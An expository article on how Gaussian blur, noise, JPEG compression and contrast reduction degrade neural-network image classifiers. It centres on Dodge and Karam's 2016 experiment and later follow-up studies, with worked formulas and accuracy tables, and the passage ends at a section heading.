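# How Blur, Noise and Compression Degrade Image Classifiers, and What Dodge and Karam (2016) Showed

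## What blur, noise and compression do to an image, and how robustness is measured

An image classifier is a program that labels what a picture contains, such as a breed of cat or a type of vehicle. Since the early 2010s the best classifiers have been neural networks, which learn from large collections of labelled photographs. Most of those photographs are sharp and well lit, but classifiers are often used on poorer images, because security cameras work at night, phones move while the shutter is open, and websites compress uploads to a fraction of their size.

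In *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, Dodge and Karam (2016) of Arizona State University tested four leading networks on degraded copies of 10,000 photographs. Blur and noise cut accuracy sharply, while compression did little harm until it became extreme. Researchers have since built standard tests for this weakness and tried to train networks to overcome it. Their results depend considerably on which kind of damage they chose and how they measured the loss of accuracy.

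In this literature, a corruption is a change to an image that is not tailored to the classifier and does not alter the correct label. For example, the correct label for a blurred photo of a cat is still "cat". The clean image is the image before the change. Severity is the strength of the change, which experimenters usually set in discrete steps.

### Images and classifiers

A digital image is a grid of numbers, and every corruption is arithmetic on those numbers. Each cell, or pixel, of a greyscale image holds one value, from 0 (black) to 255 (white) in the usual 8-bit convention that Birchfield (2026) starts from in *Introduction to Computer Vision*. A colour pixel holds three values, for red, green and blue, so a colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, the example in *Basic intro to digital images*, contains about 6.2 million numbers.

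A classifier turns this grid into one score for each class. For ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs for training and testing in the 2010s, it produces 1,000 scores. The network's last layer, the softmax, converts each raw score z to exp(z) divided by the sum of exp(z) over all classes, which makes the scores positive and makes them sum to one. Dodge and Karam read the result as the network's confidence in each class. There is normally no class for "cannot tell", so even an image blurred beyond recognition gets 1,000 scores that sum to one, with some class scoring highest.

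All four networks in the 2016 experiment were convolutional. A convolutional network slides small filters over the image. Each filter is a grid of learned weights a few pixels across, and it responds strongly wherever the pixels beneath it match its pattern. Later layers apply filters to the responses of earlier layers, so the first layers detect edges and textures and the last ones detect whole arrangements of parts.

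Vision transformers, which became widely used after 2020, cut the image into square patches, commonly 16 pixels on a side, and turn each patch into a list of numbers. Each layer then updates every patch's list with a weighted mix of the others, using weights that the network computes from the patches. Information can therefore pass between opposite corners of the image in a single layer, whereas a convolutional filter combines only nearby values.

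Training works in much the same way for both designs. The training program compares the network's scores with the known labels and adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error. Fine-tuning trains an already trained network further on new data, usually with far fewer images than the original training used. It is the obvious thing to try against corruption, since it is easy to blur a few thousand labelled photographs and continue training on them.

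### Noise, blur, compression and contrast

Gaussian noise adds a random number to each colour value of each pixel. Each number is drawn independently from a bell curve centred on zero, and the curve's standard deviation σ sets the severity. About two thirds of the changes are smaller than σ, and about 95% are smaller than 2σ. Low light and cheap sensors produce similar noise. Dodge and Karam varied σ from 10 to 100. At σ = 10, a pixel value of 120 will mostly land between 110 and 130. At σ = 100, many values would fall outside the range from 0 to 255, and software normally sets them to the nearest limit.

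Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. The weight at distance r is proportional to exp(−r²/2σ²), and the weights sum to one so that the image keeps its overall brightness. For blur, σ is a width in pixels, while for noise it is the size of the change in pixel values, so "σ = 10" describes very heavy blur but mild noise.

Blur usually comes from missed focus or movement. Dodge and Karam also used it to imitate small or distant objects, which a camera captures with few pixels. Gaussian blur is a convenient approximation of all these effects, but it doesn't match any of them exactly. A moving camera, for instance, smears the picture along its path, whereas Gaussian blur spreads it equally in every direction. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, warn that a system that withstands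 a benchmark's Gaussian blur may still fail under real defocus or motion, even when the pictures look alike.

Lossy compression stores an image in fewer bytes by discarding detail that people are unlikely to miss. Phones and websites routinely use it to save storage and speed up transmission. JPEG, the most common format, works on small blocks of the image and has a quality setting that runs up to 100, with lower settings discarding more. At quality 75, Birchfield compressed a photograph from 115,200 bytes to 11,034 bytes. Viewers of a typical photograph won't notice the loss at this setting unless they zoom in. At quality 10, they can easily see squares in the image and false ripples beside sharp edges. JPEG2000, a later format that Dodge and Karam also tested, compresses by a different method.

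Contrast reduction blends the image with a uniform grey. If α is the share of the original that remains and g is the grey value, a pixel value x becomes αx + (1 − α)g. With α = 0.5 and a mid-grey of 128, black rises to 64 and white falls to about 192. Haze and flat lighting have this effect. Unlike blur or noise, moderate contrast reduction is nearly reversible, because anyone who knows α and g can recover the original values, apart from rounding errors.

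### High and low frequencies

Much of the later work describes corruptions by frequency. In a pattern of smooth light and dark stripes, the frequency f is the number of stripe cycles per pixel, so a pattern that repeats every 10 pixels has f = 0.1. Any image is a sum of such patterns with different frequencies, strengths and orientations. Low frequencies produce the broad variations in light and colour, and high frequencies produce fine detail such as texture and the sharpness of edges.

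Gaussian blur has a simple effect in these terms. It leaves each stripe pattern in place and only weakens it, by a factor that depends on the frequency. The textbook chapter *Blur Filters* gives the factor as exp(−w²σ²/2), where w is the frequency in radians per pixel. One cycle is 2π radians, so w = 2πf, and the factor becomes

exp(−2π²σ²f²).

When σ = 2, the exponent for a pattern that repeats every 10 pixels is −2π² × 4 × 0.01, or about −0.79, so the pattern keeps 45% of its strength. For a pattern that repeats every 4 pixels, the exponent is about −4.9, and less than 1% remains. The same calculation gives the following shares of remaining strength for other blur widths within the range of 1 to 9 pixels that Dodge and Karam used.

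| Blur width σ (pixels) | Pattern repeating every 4 pixels | Every 10 pixels | Every 40 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 82% | 99% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 45% | 95% |
| 4 | under 0.001% | 4% | 82% |
| 9 | practically nothing | under 0.001% | 37% |

Both σ and f are squared, so the loss comes on abruptly. A blur of 2 pixels already removes the finest texture in the picture, while the broad shapes hardly change.

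*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) shows that natural images have most of their strength in the low frequencies, while Gaussian noise spreads evenly over all of them. Noise therefore hides fine detail first, because that detail is weak to begin with. Broad features survive because independent errors mostly cancel when averaged over many pixels. Averaging over a block of 10 by 10 pixels, for example, reduces noise of σ = 50 to σ = 5.

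Contrast reduction multiplies the patterns at every frequency by the same factor α. Most of a photograph's strength is in the low frequencies, so most of the loss is there too. Yin and colleagues therefore class contrast reduction, along with fog, as a low-frequency corruption.

JPEG also discards high frequencies, but it can do less harm than blur because it is more selective. Blur weakens all fine patterns by a fixed factor, whereas JPEG mainly drops the ones that were already faint and largely preserves strong edges.

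Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on ImageNet pictures from which they had filtered out most frequencies. With only the lowest frequencies left, the pictures looked like blobs of colour, but a network still labelled over 30% of them correctly. With only the high frequencies left, which carry fine detail, the pictures were nearly invisible to a person, but accuracy reached 50%. Because these networks had nothing else to learn from, the experiment doesn't show that an ordinary network relies on the same frequencies. It does make it quite believable that a classifier trained on clean photographs relies on detail that a little blur or noise destroys.

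### Measuring accuracy and damage

Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the classifier gives the correct label its highest score. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct label is among the five highest-scoring. Researchers report top-5 accuracy on ImageNet because many of its photographs show several objects but are labeled for only one, usually the dominant one. If a photograph labeled "sofa" also shows a dog, a classifier that ranks "dog" first and "sofa" second is counted as correct under top-5 accuracy but not top-1. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would give a top-1 accuracy of 0.1% and a top-5 accuracy of 0.5%. Some papers report error instead, which is 100% minus accuracy.

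A measure of the damage to the image itself is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR. Take the difference between each pixel value in the clean image and its counterpart in the degraded one, square the differences, and average them to get the mean squared error, MSE. Then

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE),

in decibels (dB). Higher means closer to the original, and halving every pixel's error adds about 6 dB. For Gaussian noise the MSE is simply σ², if one ignores the cutting-off at 0 and 255, so Dodge and Karam's noise levels run from about 28 dB at σ = 10 down to about 8 dB at σ = 100. Compressed photographs typically score between 30 and 50 dB.

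PSNR can show how uneven severity scales are. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a test set with each corruption at severity levels from 1 to 5. When Becker and colleagues applied corruptions of this family to everyday photographs, level-3 Gaussian noise left the pictures at a PSNR of 15.8 dB, Gaussian blur at 22.9 dB and JPEG at 26.7 dB. A network may therefore do worse on level-3 noise than on level-3 JPEG simply because the noise altered the images more.

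Matching the corruptions by PSNR would not make the comparison fair either, because PSNR counts all pixel differences alike, whether or not they hide the object. In the same measurements, the level-3 brightness change had a PSNR of 12.9 dB, which puts it further from the original than the noise, although the object in a brightened photograph is usually easy to recognize.

### Average case and worst case

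Robustness can mean accuracy on average or accuracy at the worst, and Hendrycks and Dietterich write out both. Let f be the classifier, and let (x, y) be an image and its correct label, drawn from the distribution D of ordinary test images. Ordinary accuracy is the probability P that f(x) = y. Corruption robustness is

E_{c∼C} [ P_{(x,y)∼D} ( f(c(x)) = y ) ].

To compute corruption robustness, we apply each corruption c in a set C to the test images, measure the share that the classifier still gets right, and average those shares over the corruptions. The E stands for this average. A classifier that scored 70% under JPEG, 40% under noise and 25% under blur would have a corruption robustness of 45% over those three. Ideally, each corruption would count in proportion to how often it occurs in the world. Benchmarks usually weight their corruptions equally instead, as ImageNet-C does in its summary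 score, the mCE, so the average depends on which corruptions the designers put in C.

Hendrycks and Dietterich give worst-case, or adversarial, robustness as

min_{‖δ‖ₚ < b} P_{(x,y)∼D} ( f(x + δ) = y ).

Here δ is a set of changes, one for each pixel value, and ‖δ‖ₚ is its overall size. With p = ∞ the size is the largest single change, and with p = 2 it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The budget b keeps δ small, often too small for a person to see. The formula uses the δ within that budget that lowers accuracy the most. This δ depends on the classifier, so an attacker has to compute it for a particular network, whereas fog or a dirty lens is the same for every network. Dodge and Karam thought such carefully chosen noise was unlikely to occur in practice, but other researchers dispute this.

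Because the minimum in the formula is outside the probability, the same δ applies to every image. Attackers more often compute a separate δ for each image. Robustness to those attacks is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly under every δ within the budget. This share is always less than or equal to the value the formula gives.

A classifier's average accuracy can be far higher than its worst-case accuracy. Suppose it labels a photograph correctly under 999,999 of every million random changes within the budget. Its average accuracy on that photograph is 99.9999%, but its worst-case accuracy is zero, because an attacker needs only one change that causes an error.

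## Dodge and Karam (2016): four networks tested on degraded photographs

Before 2016, researchers who added random noise or blur to a classifier's images were mostly interested in adversarial perturbations. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), an early paper on the subject, compared adversarially altered handwritten digits with digits that had Gaussian noise added. *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2014) examined blur as a possible defense. Blurring every input to a small convolutional network undid more than half of the adversarial perturbations but raised test error by 3%.

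Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, came closer to measuring what noise does to an ImageNet classifier. They added Gaussian noise to 25 photographs that a network called OverFeat labelled correctly, and found the labels very stable. But the noise was weak, because they scaled it to the adversarial perturbations, whose standard deviation averaged only 1.9 on the scale from 0 to 255. The strongest noise had 32 times the variance of those perturbations, or a standard deviation of about 11 for a typical image, which is roughly the weakest noise Dodge and Karam tested.

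Dodge and Karam presented their paper in 2016 at the International Conference on Quality of Multimedia Experience. They described it as the first large-scale evaluation of deep networks on natural images with several types and levels of damage. They wanted to know how severe the damage must be before accuracy begins to fall, and whether the network's structure makes a difference.

### The networks, the photographs and the damage

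Dodge and Karam chose four commonly used networks and downloaded their pretrained weights from Caffe, a software library. All four had been trained on the 1.2 million photographs in ImageNet's training set.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Fully connected layers | Convolutional layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caffe Reference | 61 | 3 | 5 |
| VGG-CNN-S | 102 | 3 | 5 |
| VGG-16 | 138 | 3 | 13 |
| GoogLeNet | 7 | 1 | 21, of the inception type |

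In a fully connected layer, every unit takes in all the outputs of the previous layer, instead of a small neighbourhood. The Caffe Reference model is a copy of AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. VGG-CNN-S has the same general design but smaller filters in its first layer (7 by 7 pixels instead of 11 by 11), and is more accurate. VGG-16 is much deeper. GoogLeNet is deeper still, and its inception layers apply filters of several sizes in parallel and merge the results, which requires far fewer parameters.

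The test photographs came from ImageNet's validation set, which the networks had not trained on. To save computing time, Dodge and Karam used 10,000 of its 50,000 images, picking ten at random from each of the 1,000 classes. That sample is large enough that the random choice of photographs shifts a measured accuracy by at most about one percentage point, 95% of the time.

They then made degraded copies, applying one corruption at a time.

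| Corruption | Severity setting | Range | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | quality | 2 to 20 | 2 |
| JPEG2000 | PSNR of the compressed image | 20 to 40 dB | 2 dB |
| Gaussian noise | σ in pixel values | 10 to 100 | 10 |
| Gaussian blur | σ in pixels | 1 to 9 | 1 |
| Contrast reduction | blending factor with grey | 0 to 1 | 0.1 |

This makes 51 settings, or about half a million pictures for each network to label. The experiment tests JPEG quality only from 20 down, because initial trials showed no significant loss of accuracy between 100 and 20. Few people would choose such low settings for their own photographs.

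### What happened to accuracy

Dodge and Karam present nearly all their results as curves and give few numbers in the text. All four networks lost accuracy quickly as blur increased, and even moderate blur caused a large drop. In their example, VGG-16 correctly labelled a photograph of a Persian cat, but labelled it "toy poodle" after a blur of σ = 2.

In *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016) confirmed the loss on VGG-16 with a separate test and did publish their accuracy figures. They resized every validation photograph so that its shorter side measured 384 pixels, blurred it, and resized it again before giving it to the network. The table shows top-5 accuracy for three final sizes.

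| Shorter side at the network | No blur | Gaussian blur, σ = 4 | Gaussian blur, σ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 pixels | 76.1% | 56.3% | 30.2% |
| 256 pixels | 90.9% | 62.4% | 17.4% |
| 512 pixels | 90.8% | 19.8% | 3.4% |

On sharp pictures, the network did equally well at 256 and 512 pixels. With the same blur added, it got 62% right at one size and 20% at the other. Enlarging a picture also enlarges its blur, so a σ of 4 pixels at the original size becomes 5.3 pixels at the largest size and 2.7 at the middle one. A blur width in pixels therefore means little without the size of the picture. ImageNet photographs come in many sizes, and Dodge and Karam do not state whether they blurred them before or after resizing. Their finding that accuracy drops early is reliable enough, but their σ values are not reliable thresholds for another camera or network.

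Noise produced a similar decline, although accuracy fell more slowly for VGG-16 and GoogLeNet than for the two shallower networks. At σ = 90, average accuracy was below 20%. BVLC (2015), the Berkeley group behind Caffe, reports that the Caffe Reference model has a top-1 accuracy of 57.4% and a top-5 accuracy of 80.4% on clean images. Dodge and Karam say that people can still easily recognise the objects at σ = 90. They did not test people in this experiment, but in preliminary trials for *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (2017), they found that people were still highly accurate at σ = 100.

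The paper also shows a noisy version of the Persian cat, which VGG-16 labelled "chow-chow". The caption gives the noise as σ² = 50, which would make σ about 7. That is below the range in the experiment, so σ² may be a mistake for σ.

Borkar and Karam (2017), in *DeepCorrect*, reported average accuracy over nearly the same ranges of blur (1 to 6 pixels) and noise (10 to 100). AlexNet's top-1 accuracy fell from 56.9% on clean images to 23.1% under blur and 23.8% under noise. ResNet-18, a newer network, fell from 69.1% to 38.4% under blur and 32.6% under noise. Karam also co-wrote the 2016 paper, so this test is less independent than the one by Vasiljevic and colleagues, but it shows that the weakness was not limited to the four networks tested in 2016. Bergstrom (2023), in *Understanding Image Quality for Deep Learning-Based Computer Vision*, found the same general pattern of a fairly smooth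 decline as blur or noise increases.

Compression did far less harm than blur or noise. Accuracy began to drop only when JPEG quality fell below 10 or the PSNR of the JPEG2000 images fell below 30 dB. Dodge and Karam called this surprising and concluded that we can be reasonably confident in a network's performance on compressed images as long as the compression isn't extreme. For other tasks, losses may begin at a slightly higher quality. In *On the Impact of Lossy Image and Video Compression*, Poyser, Atapour-Abarghouei and Breckon (2020) found that performance dropped significantly below a JPEG quality of about 15.

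The networks also coped well with reduced contrast. Simple arithmetic suggests why. Many filters detect edges, and their weights sum to about zero, so that they give no response in a flat area. If w is such a filter, x a patch of the image and g the grey that the patch is blended with, the response to the faded patch is

w · (αx + (1 − α)g) = α (w · x),

because the grey part cancels. All the edges in the picture become weaker by the same factor α, and their relative strengths stay as they were. This can't work forever. When nothing of the original remains, the picture is plain grey and the network can only guess, so the curve has to collapse somewhere before that end of the range.

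VGG-16 did best under every corruption and at every severity. It was also the most accurate on clean images, so its lead on degraded images may not mean it is more robust.

Dodge and Karam also recorded the networks' confidence in the correct class for a few photographs, and it fell as the image got worse, for all networks and all corruptions. This could mean that a network becomes unsure or that it becomes confident in a wrong answer. Vasiljevic and colleagues measured how widely VGG-16 spread its confidence over the 1,000 classes, using the entropy of the scores. The average entropy was 1.18 for sharp images and 3.80 under heavy defocus blur. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the change is equivalent to spreading confidence evenly over about 45 classes instead of about 3. So VGG-16 usually became unsure, at least under blur. An application could treat high entropy as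 a warning and ask for another photograph.

### Inside the network

To find out why blur and noise reduce accuracy so much, Dodge and Karam compared filter outputs in VGG-16's first and last convolutional layers for the clean, blurred and noisy versions of the Persian cat image.

Blur changed the first layer's outputs only slightly but the last layer's a great deal. Dodge and Karam concluded that small differences in the first layer grow as they pass through the network. Noise had an obvious effect on the first layer, where it activated many of the filters. By the last layer the outputs no longer looked noisy, but they were very different from those for the clean image.

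A simple filter can detect vertical edges by subtracting each pixel from its right-hand neighbour. In a flat part of a clean photograph, its output is zero. Noise of σ = 50 adds an independent error to each pixel, so the output varies randomly with a standard deviation of 50 × √2, or about 71. These networks set negative outputs to zero, which leaves false edges across about half of the flat area. A real edge between two areas that differ by 100 grey levels gives an output of 100, which barely stands out from the noise.

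Blur weakens edges without creating false ones. With σ = 2, the step of 100 becomes a gentle ramp and the filter's largest output drops to about 20, but that output stays in the right place and flat areas still give zero. Later layers respond only when a combination of such outputs is strong enough, so a weakened edge can have no effect on them, which is one way a modest change in the image can become a large change in later layers.

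Dodge and Karam judged the changes to be slight by eye, from pictures of the outputs for a single photograph, and didn't measure them. Much of any photograph is smooth, and blur hardly affects the smooth parts, so two sets of outputs can look alike even where the sharpest edges have fallen to a fifth of their former strength. The analysis illustrates what may be happening, but it can't show which of the changes caused the wrong label.

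Borkar and Karam found a way to test that. They ran a degraded image through the network, but replaced the output of one filter with the output that the same filter gives for the clean image. If accuracy rises, the damage to that filter was part of the problem. They defined a filter's correction priority as

τ = p_swp − p_b,

where p_b is the network's accuracy on degraded images and p_swp is its accuracy after the swap. They computed τ for every filter, using 5,000 ImageNet photographs.

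In AlexNet's first layer, the filters whose damage mattered most under blur were mainly edge detectors, most of them insensitive to colour. Under noise, they were a mixture of edge detectors and filters that respond to blobs of particular colours. This fits the arithmetic above, since blur softens edges but leaves broad patches of colour alone, while noise disturbs both. Borkar and Karam also found that correcting the worst-affected half of the filters in any single layer recovers much of the lost accuracy. Correcting all of them would recover everything, because AlexNet's later layers receive no other information. The result is interesting because it shows that the damage is uneven and that some filters matter much more than others.

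### Did blur do its damage by removing texture?

Dodge and Karam suggested that the networks may rely on specific textures, such as fur, and that blur hurts them by removing those textures. This idea later became popular, but the evidence for it is mixed.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 96% of the time, AlexNet 43%, GoogLeNet 31% and VGG-16 17%.

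That supports the first half of the suggestion, that these networks rely on texture. But there is some evidence against the second half, that blur does its damage mainly by removing texture. If that were so, we would expect VGG-16 to suffer most from blur, but it suffered least. The comparison isn't decisive, because the networks differ in many other ways.

Geirhos and colleagues also ran a cleaner comparison, with one network design and two sets of training images. They trained a ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, on ImageNet photographs whose textures they had replaced with the styles of random paintings. Its share of shape-based answers rose from 22% to 81%. It was more accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50 under almost every corruption they tried, but less accurate under blur, so a network can evidently rely less on texture and still be vulnerable to blur. Geirhos and colleagues suspect that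 the painted images contain too much fine detail and that the network came to depend on sharp edges. When they trained on painted and ordinary images together, the network improved on several of ImageNet-C's blurs, including defocus and motion blur.

Blur also removes shape, which is a problem for the texture explanation. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, measured how much of each remains after various filters. On their scale, where the untouched image scores 1, a Gaussian blur of σ = 2 left 0.35 of the texture and 0.66 of the shape. A bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but is designed to keep the edges between them, left 0.52 of the texture and 0.80 of the shape.

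They then tested a standard ResNet-50 on 16 broad categories, such as dog or boat. The network kept 80% of its original accuracy with the bilateral filter. It kept only 28% when they cut each picture into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffled the squares, which leaves texture intact but breaks up the parts of objects. People kept 76% in the same test. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape, meaning the outlines of parts such as an ear or a wheel.

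The bilateral filter left half the texture in place, so its mild effect doesn't prove that texture is unimportant. But the results make it likely that softened edges and blurred parts account for much of what Dodge and Karam saw. Their own filter analysis and Borkar and Karam's both support this.

### Did depth protect the better networks?

VGG-16 and GoogLeNet lost less accuracy under noise than the two networks with five convolutional layers. Dodge and Karam suggested that a deeper network has more capacity to learn features that noise doesn't affect. Four networks are too few to confirm this explanation, since they also differ in filter size, number of parameters and accuracy on clean images.

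Hendrycks and Dietterich tested shallower and deeper versions of the same designs, which allows a better comparison. The table gives each network's clean top-1 error and its corruption error, which is the sum of the network's errors over the five severity levels divided by the same sum for AlexNet. A value of 90 means the network made 90% as many errors as AlexNet.

| Network | Clean error | Gaussian noise | Defocus blur | Contrast | JPEG |
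|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 97 | 92 | 86 | 100 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 89 | 89 | 80 | 94 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 87 | 84 | 78 | 85 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 80 | 75 | 71 | 77 |

In both families, the deeper network makes fewer errors in every column. The VGG networks also mostly keep their lead over AlexNet, though VGG-11 does no better than AlexNet under JPEG compression.

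However, the deeper networks also make fewer errors on clean images, and much of that advantage disappears under corruption. VGG-19 makes 63% as many errors as AlexNet on clean photographs, but 89% as many under noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore computed a second score, which first subtracts each network's clean error and so measures only the increase in error under corruption. By this score, robustness hardly changed from AlexNet to the ResNets, and if anything got slightly worse.

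Batch normalisation, a step that rescales the outputs of each layer during training, also helps. Adding it to VGG-19 lowered the network's corruption error under Gaussian noise from 89 to 82, about the same reduction as going from 11 layers to 19.

Whether the deeper network looks more robust depends on how the decline is measured. In Borkar and Karam's averages, the deeper ResNet-18 lost more accuracy under noise than AlexNet (36.6 percentage points against 33.2) but kept a larger share of its original accuracy (47% against 42%). Anyone choosing a network for noisy images should probably ignore both calculations and pick the one with the higher accuracy on noisy images. The deeper networks are more accurate on those images, whatever the reason.

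### The corruptions were not equally strong

The 2016 paper is best known for concluding that networks are sensitive to blur and noise but resilient to compression. This comparison depends on how strong each corruption was, and Dodge and Karam did not match their strengths. The PSNR formula gives a rough way to compare the strengths of the noise and compression.

The mildest noise in the experiment (σ = 10) had a PSNR of 28.1 dB. JPEG2000 compression began to reduce accuracy when the PSNR fell below 30 dB, so even the mildest noise caused a larger pixel error than compression did at that threshold.

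For ordinary JPEG, the PSNR depends on the photograph. *Compression Artifacts Reduction by a Deep Convolutional Network* (2015) gives an average of 27.8 dB at quality 10 for a standard set of 29 test images, and *A New Convolutional Network-in-Network Structure and Its Applications* (2017) gives 30.1 dB at quality 20 for the same set. ImageNet photographs will differ somewhat, but these values are close enough for a comparison. The last column of the table converts each PSNR into a typical error per pixel value, 255 / 10^(PSNR/20). For noise, this error is σ.

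| Setting in the 2016 experiment | PSNR | Typical pixel error |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG2000, mildest | 40 dB | 2.6 |
| JPEG quality 20, mildest | about 30 dB | 8 |
| JPEG2000, where accuracy begins to fall | 30 dB | 8.1 |
| Noise, mildest (σ = 10) | 28.1 dB | 10 |
| JPEG quality 10, where accuracy begins to fall | about 28 dB | 10 |
| JPEG2000, most severe | 20 dB | 25.5 |
| Noise, σ = 50 | 14.2 dB | 50 |
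| Noise, σ = 90 | 9.0 dB | 90 |

Only two of the ten noise levels, σ = 10 and σ = 20, fall within the range of the JPEG2000 images. The other eight are stronger than the worst JPEG2000 setting. At σ = 90, where accuracy was below 20%, the squared error is about 75 times that of JPEG at quality 10. (The real figures for strong noise are a little lower, because pixel values can't go below 0 or above 255.)

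Most of the gap between the noise curve and the compression curves could come from the ranges of noise and compression that Dodge and Karam chose, so the experiment doesn't show that networks tolerate compression better than an equal amount of noise. That may still be true, because JPEG largely preserves strong edges and noise covers them.

Pixel error doesn't fully explain the results either, as the contrast tests show. If the pixel values in a photograph typically differ from the grey by 60, halving the contrast changes them by 30. That is a larger error than the most severe JPEG2000 setting produces, yet the networks coped well with contrast changes, so their resilience can't be a side effect of mild settings. There is no simple formula for the pixel error from blur, because it depends on how much fine detail the photograph contains.

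The practical advice about compression still holds, because we don't need to compare JPEG compression with an equal amount of noise to tell whether ordinary JPEG files will harm a classifier of this kind. The files people use are far above quality 10, where the loss of accuracy was insignificant.

### Familiar damage, single corruptions and fixed weights

Compression may also have looked harmless because the networks had been trained on mildly compressed images. ImageNet's photographs came from the web, many of them from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and most are JPEG files. Dodge and Karam treated quality 100 as the original, uncompressed image, but that original had usually been through JPEG compression already. The training images contained much less blur and noise because, as Vasiljevic and colleagues point out, people tend to upload their better photographs. This difference can hardly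 be the full explanation, since quality 10 is far rougher than a normal upload, but it means the comparison was partly between a familiar kind of damage and less familiar ones.

Dodge and Karam wrote that the Caffe Reference model and GoogLeNet performed poorly on noisy images even though both had trained with slight colour perturbations, which they thought gave the networks some exposure to noise. They seem to be mistaken about the training. BVLC's notes on the Caffe Reference model list the omission of this step as a difference from AlexNet, and Caffe's version of GoogLeNet omitted it too. In any case, the step shifts the colours of a whole image together, which is poor preparation for noise that changes every pixel independently.

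Each test image had only one corruption. A photograph taken on a phone at night is likely to have several, because the lens and the moving hand blur the scene, the sensor adds noise, and the software compresses the result. These corruptions interact, so adding up the separate losses doesn't give the combined effect. Compression may discard some of the noise along with the detail. *On Classification of Distorted Images with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) reports tests of motion blur, defocus blur and Gaussian noise, both separately and combined.

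Dodge and Karam tested the networks as downloaded, without further training. They recognized training on degraded images as the obvious remedy but left it for later, concerned that it might reduce accuracy on good images. Because all four networks failed in similar ways, they suggested that new designs might be necessary. But all four had also learned from the same mostly clean photographs, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the designs from the effect of the training. For blur, the training seems to matter more, because Vasiljevic and colleagues recovered most of VGG-16's lost accuracy by briefly fine-tuning it without changing its design.

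## JPEG compression: object classifiers and detectors of AI-generated images

The networks Dodge and Karam tested kept most of their accuracy until JPEG quality fell below 10. Following one block of pixels through JPEG compression helps explain why, and also why some other classifiers fail at quality settings where images look perfect to a person.

### How JPEG discards detail

JPEG separates an image's brightness from its colour and compresses the colour more heavily, because people see fine colour detail poorly. It divides the brightness values into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and subtracts 128 from each value so that their range centres on zero. It then represents each block as a mixture of 64 fixed patterns, which range from a flat tone through gradual changes in brightness to a fine checkerboard.

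A number called a coefficient gives the amount of each pattern, and the discrete cosine transform computes it. If f(x, y) is the value at column x and row y of the block, both counted from 0 to 7, the coefficient for horizontal frequency u and vertical frequency v is

F(u, v) = ¼ C(u) C(v) Σₓ Σᵧ f(x, y) cos[(2x + 1)uπ/16] cos[(2y + 1)vπ/16],

where C(0) = 1/√2 and C is 1 for every other frequency. This step loses nothing, because the 64 coefficients determine the 64 pixel values.

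JPEG then divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number, which loses information. To display the image, software multiplies by the step size again, so each coefficient comes back as a multiple of its step. Any coefficient smaller than half a step becomes zero. Zeros take up very little space, so the file shrinks.

The step sizes come from a table with one entry for each pattern, and the quality setting scales the whole table. In the usual software, the scaling factor is 50 divided by the quality for settings below 50, and 2 − quality/50 for settings above it. The standard brightness table has an entry of 11 for the pattern that changes most gradually from left to right, which becomes a step size of 28 at quality 20 and 55 at quality 10.

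Suppose a block has a coefficient of 26 for that slope. At quality 20, 26/28 is 0.93, which rounds to 1, and the decoder restores the coefficient as 28. At quality 10, 26/55 is 0.47, which rounds to zero, and the slope disappears.

| JPEG quality | Step for the gentle slope (entry 11) | A coefficient of 26 comes back as | Step for the finest pattern (entry 99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 1 | 26 | 8 |
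| 90 | 2 | 26 | 20 |
| 75 | 6 | 24 | 50 |
| 50 | 11 | 22 | 99 |
| 20 | 28 | 28 | 248 |
| 10 | 55 | 0 | 255 (the maximum) |

A coefficient of 26 corresponds to a change of about 9 grey levels across the block. Without it, a smoothly shaded area turns into flat tiles, the squares people notice at quality 10.

The outline of an object is usually much stronger. A vertical edge of 100 grey levels in the middle of a block has a coefficient of about 363 for the same pattern, which becomes 385 after compression at quality 10. JPEG drops some of the finer patterns that sharpen the edge, but neighbouring pixels there still differ by 58 grey levels. After a Gaussian blur of σ = 2, they would differ by only about 20.

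So strong edges were still fairly sharp at the quality setting where the 2016 networks began to fail. Below that setting, the damage grows quickly because halving the quality doubles the step. The step for the gentle slope grows by 27 as quality falls from 100 to 20, by another 27 from 20 to 10, and by 55 from 10 to 5. This fits the threshold Dodge and Karam saw, although one coefficient isn't enough to predict exactly where it should be.

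The threshold also depends on how many blocks the object covers. In *On the Impact of Perceptual Compression on Deep Learning*, Friedland, Jia and colleagues trained small networks on CIFAR-10 pictures, which are only 32 pixels wide, compressed to various qualities. Accuracy was 85.5% at quality 100, 80.7% at 75, 75.7% at 25 and 69.7% at 10. They place the best compromise at a quality of about 20 and describe the loss above it as marginal, but a drop of ten percentage points by quality 25 is not small. In such small pictures, an ear or a wheel is only a few pixels wide, so recognising it requires the fine patterns that JPEG drops first.

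### Tasks that need more than a label

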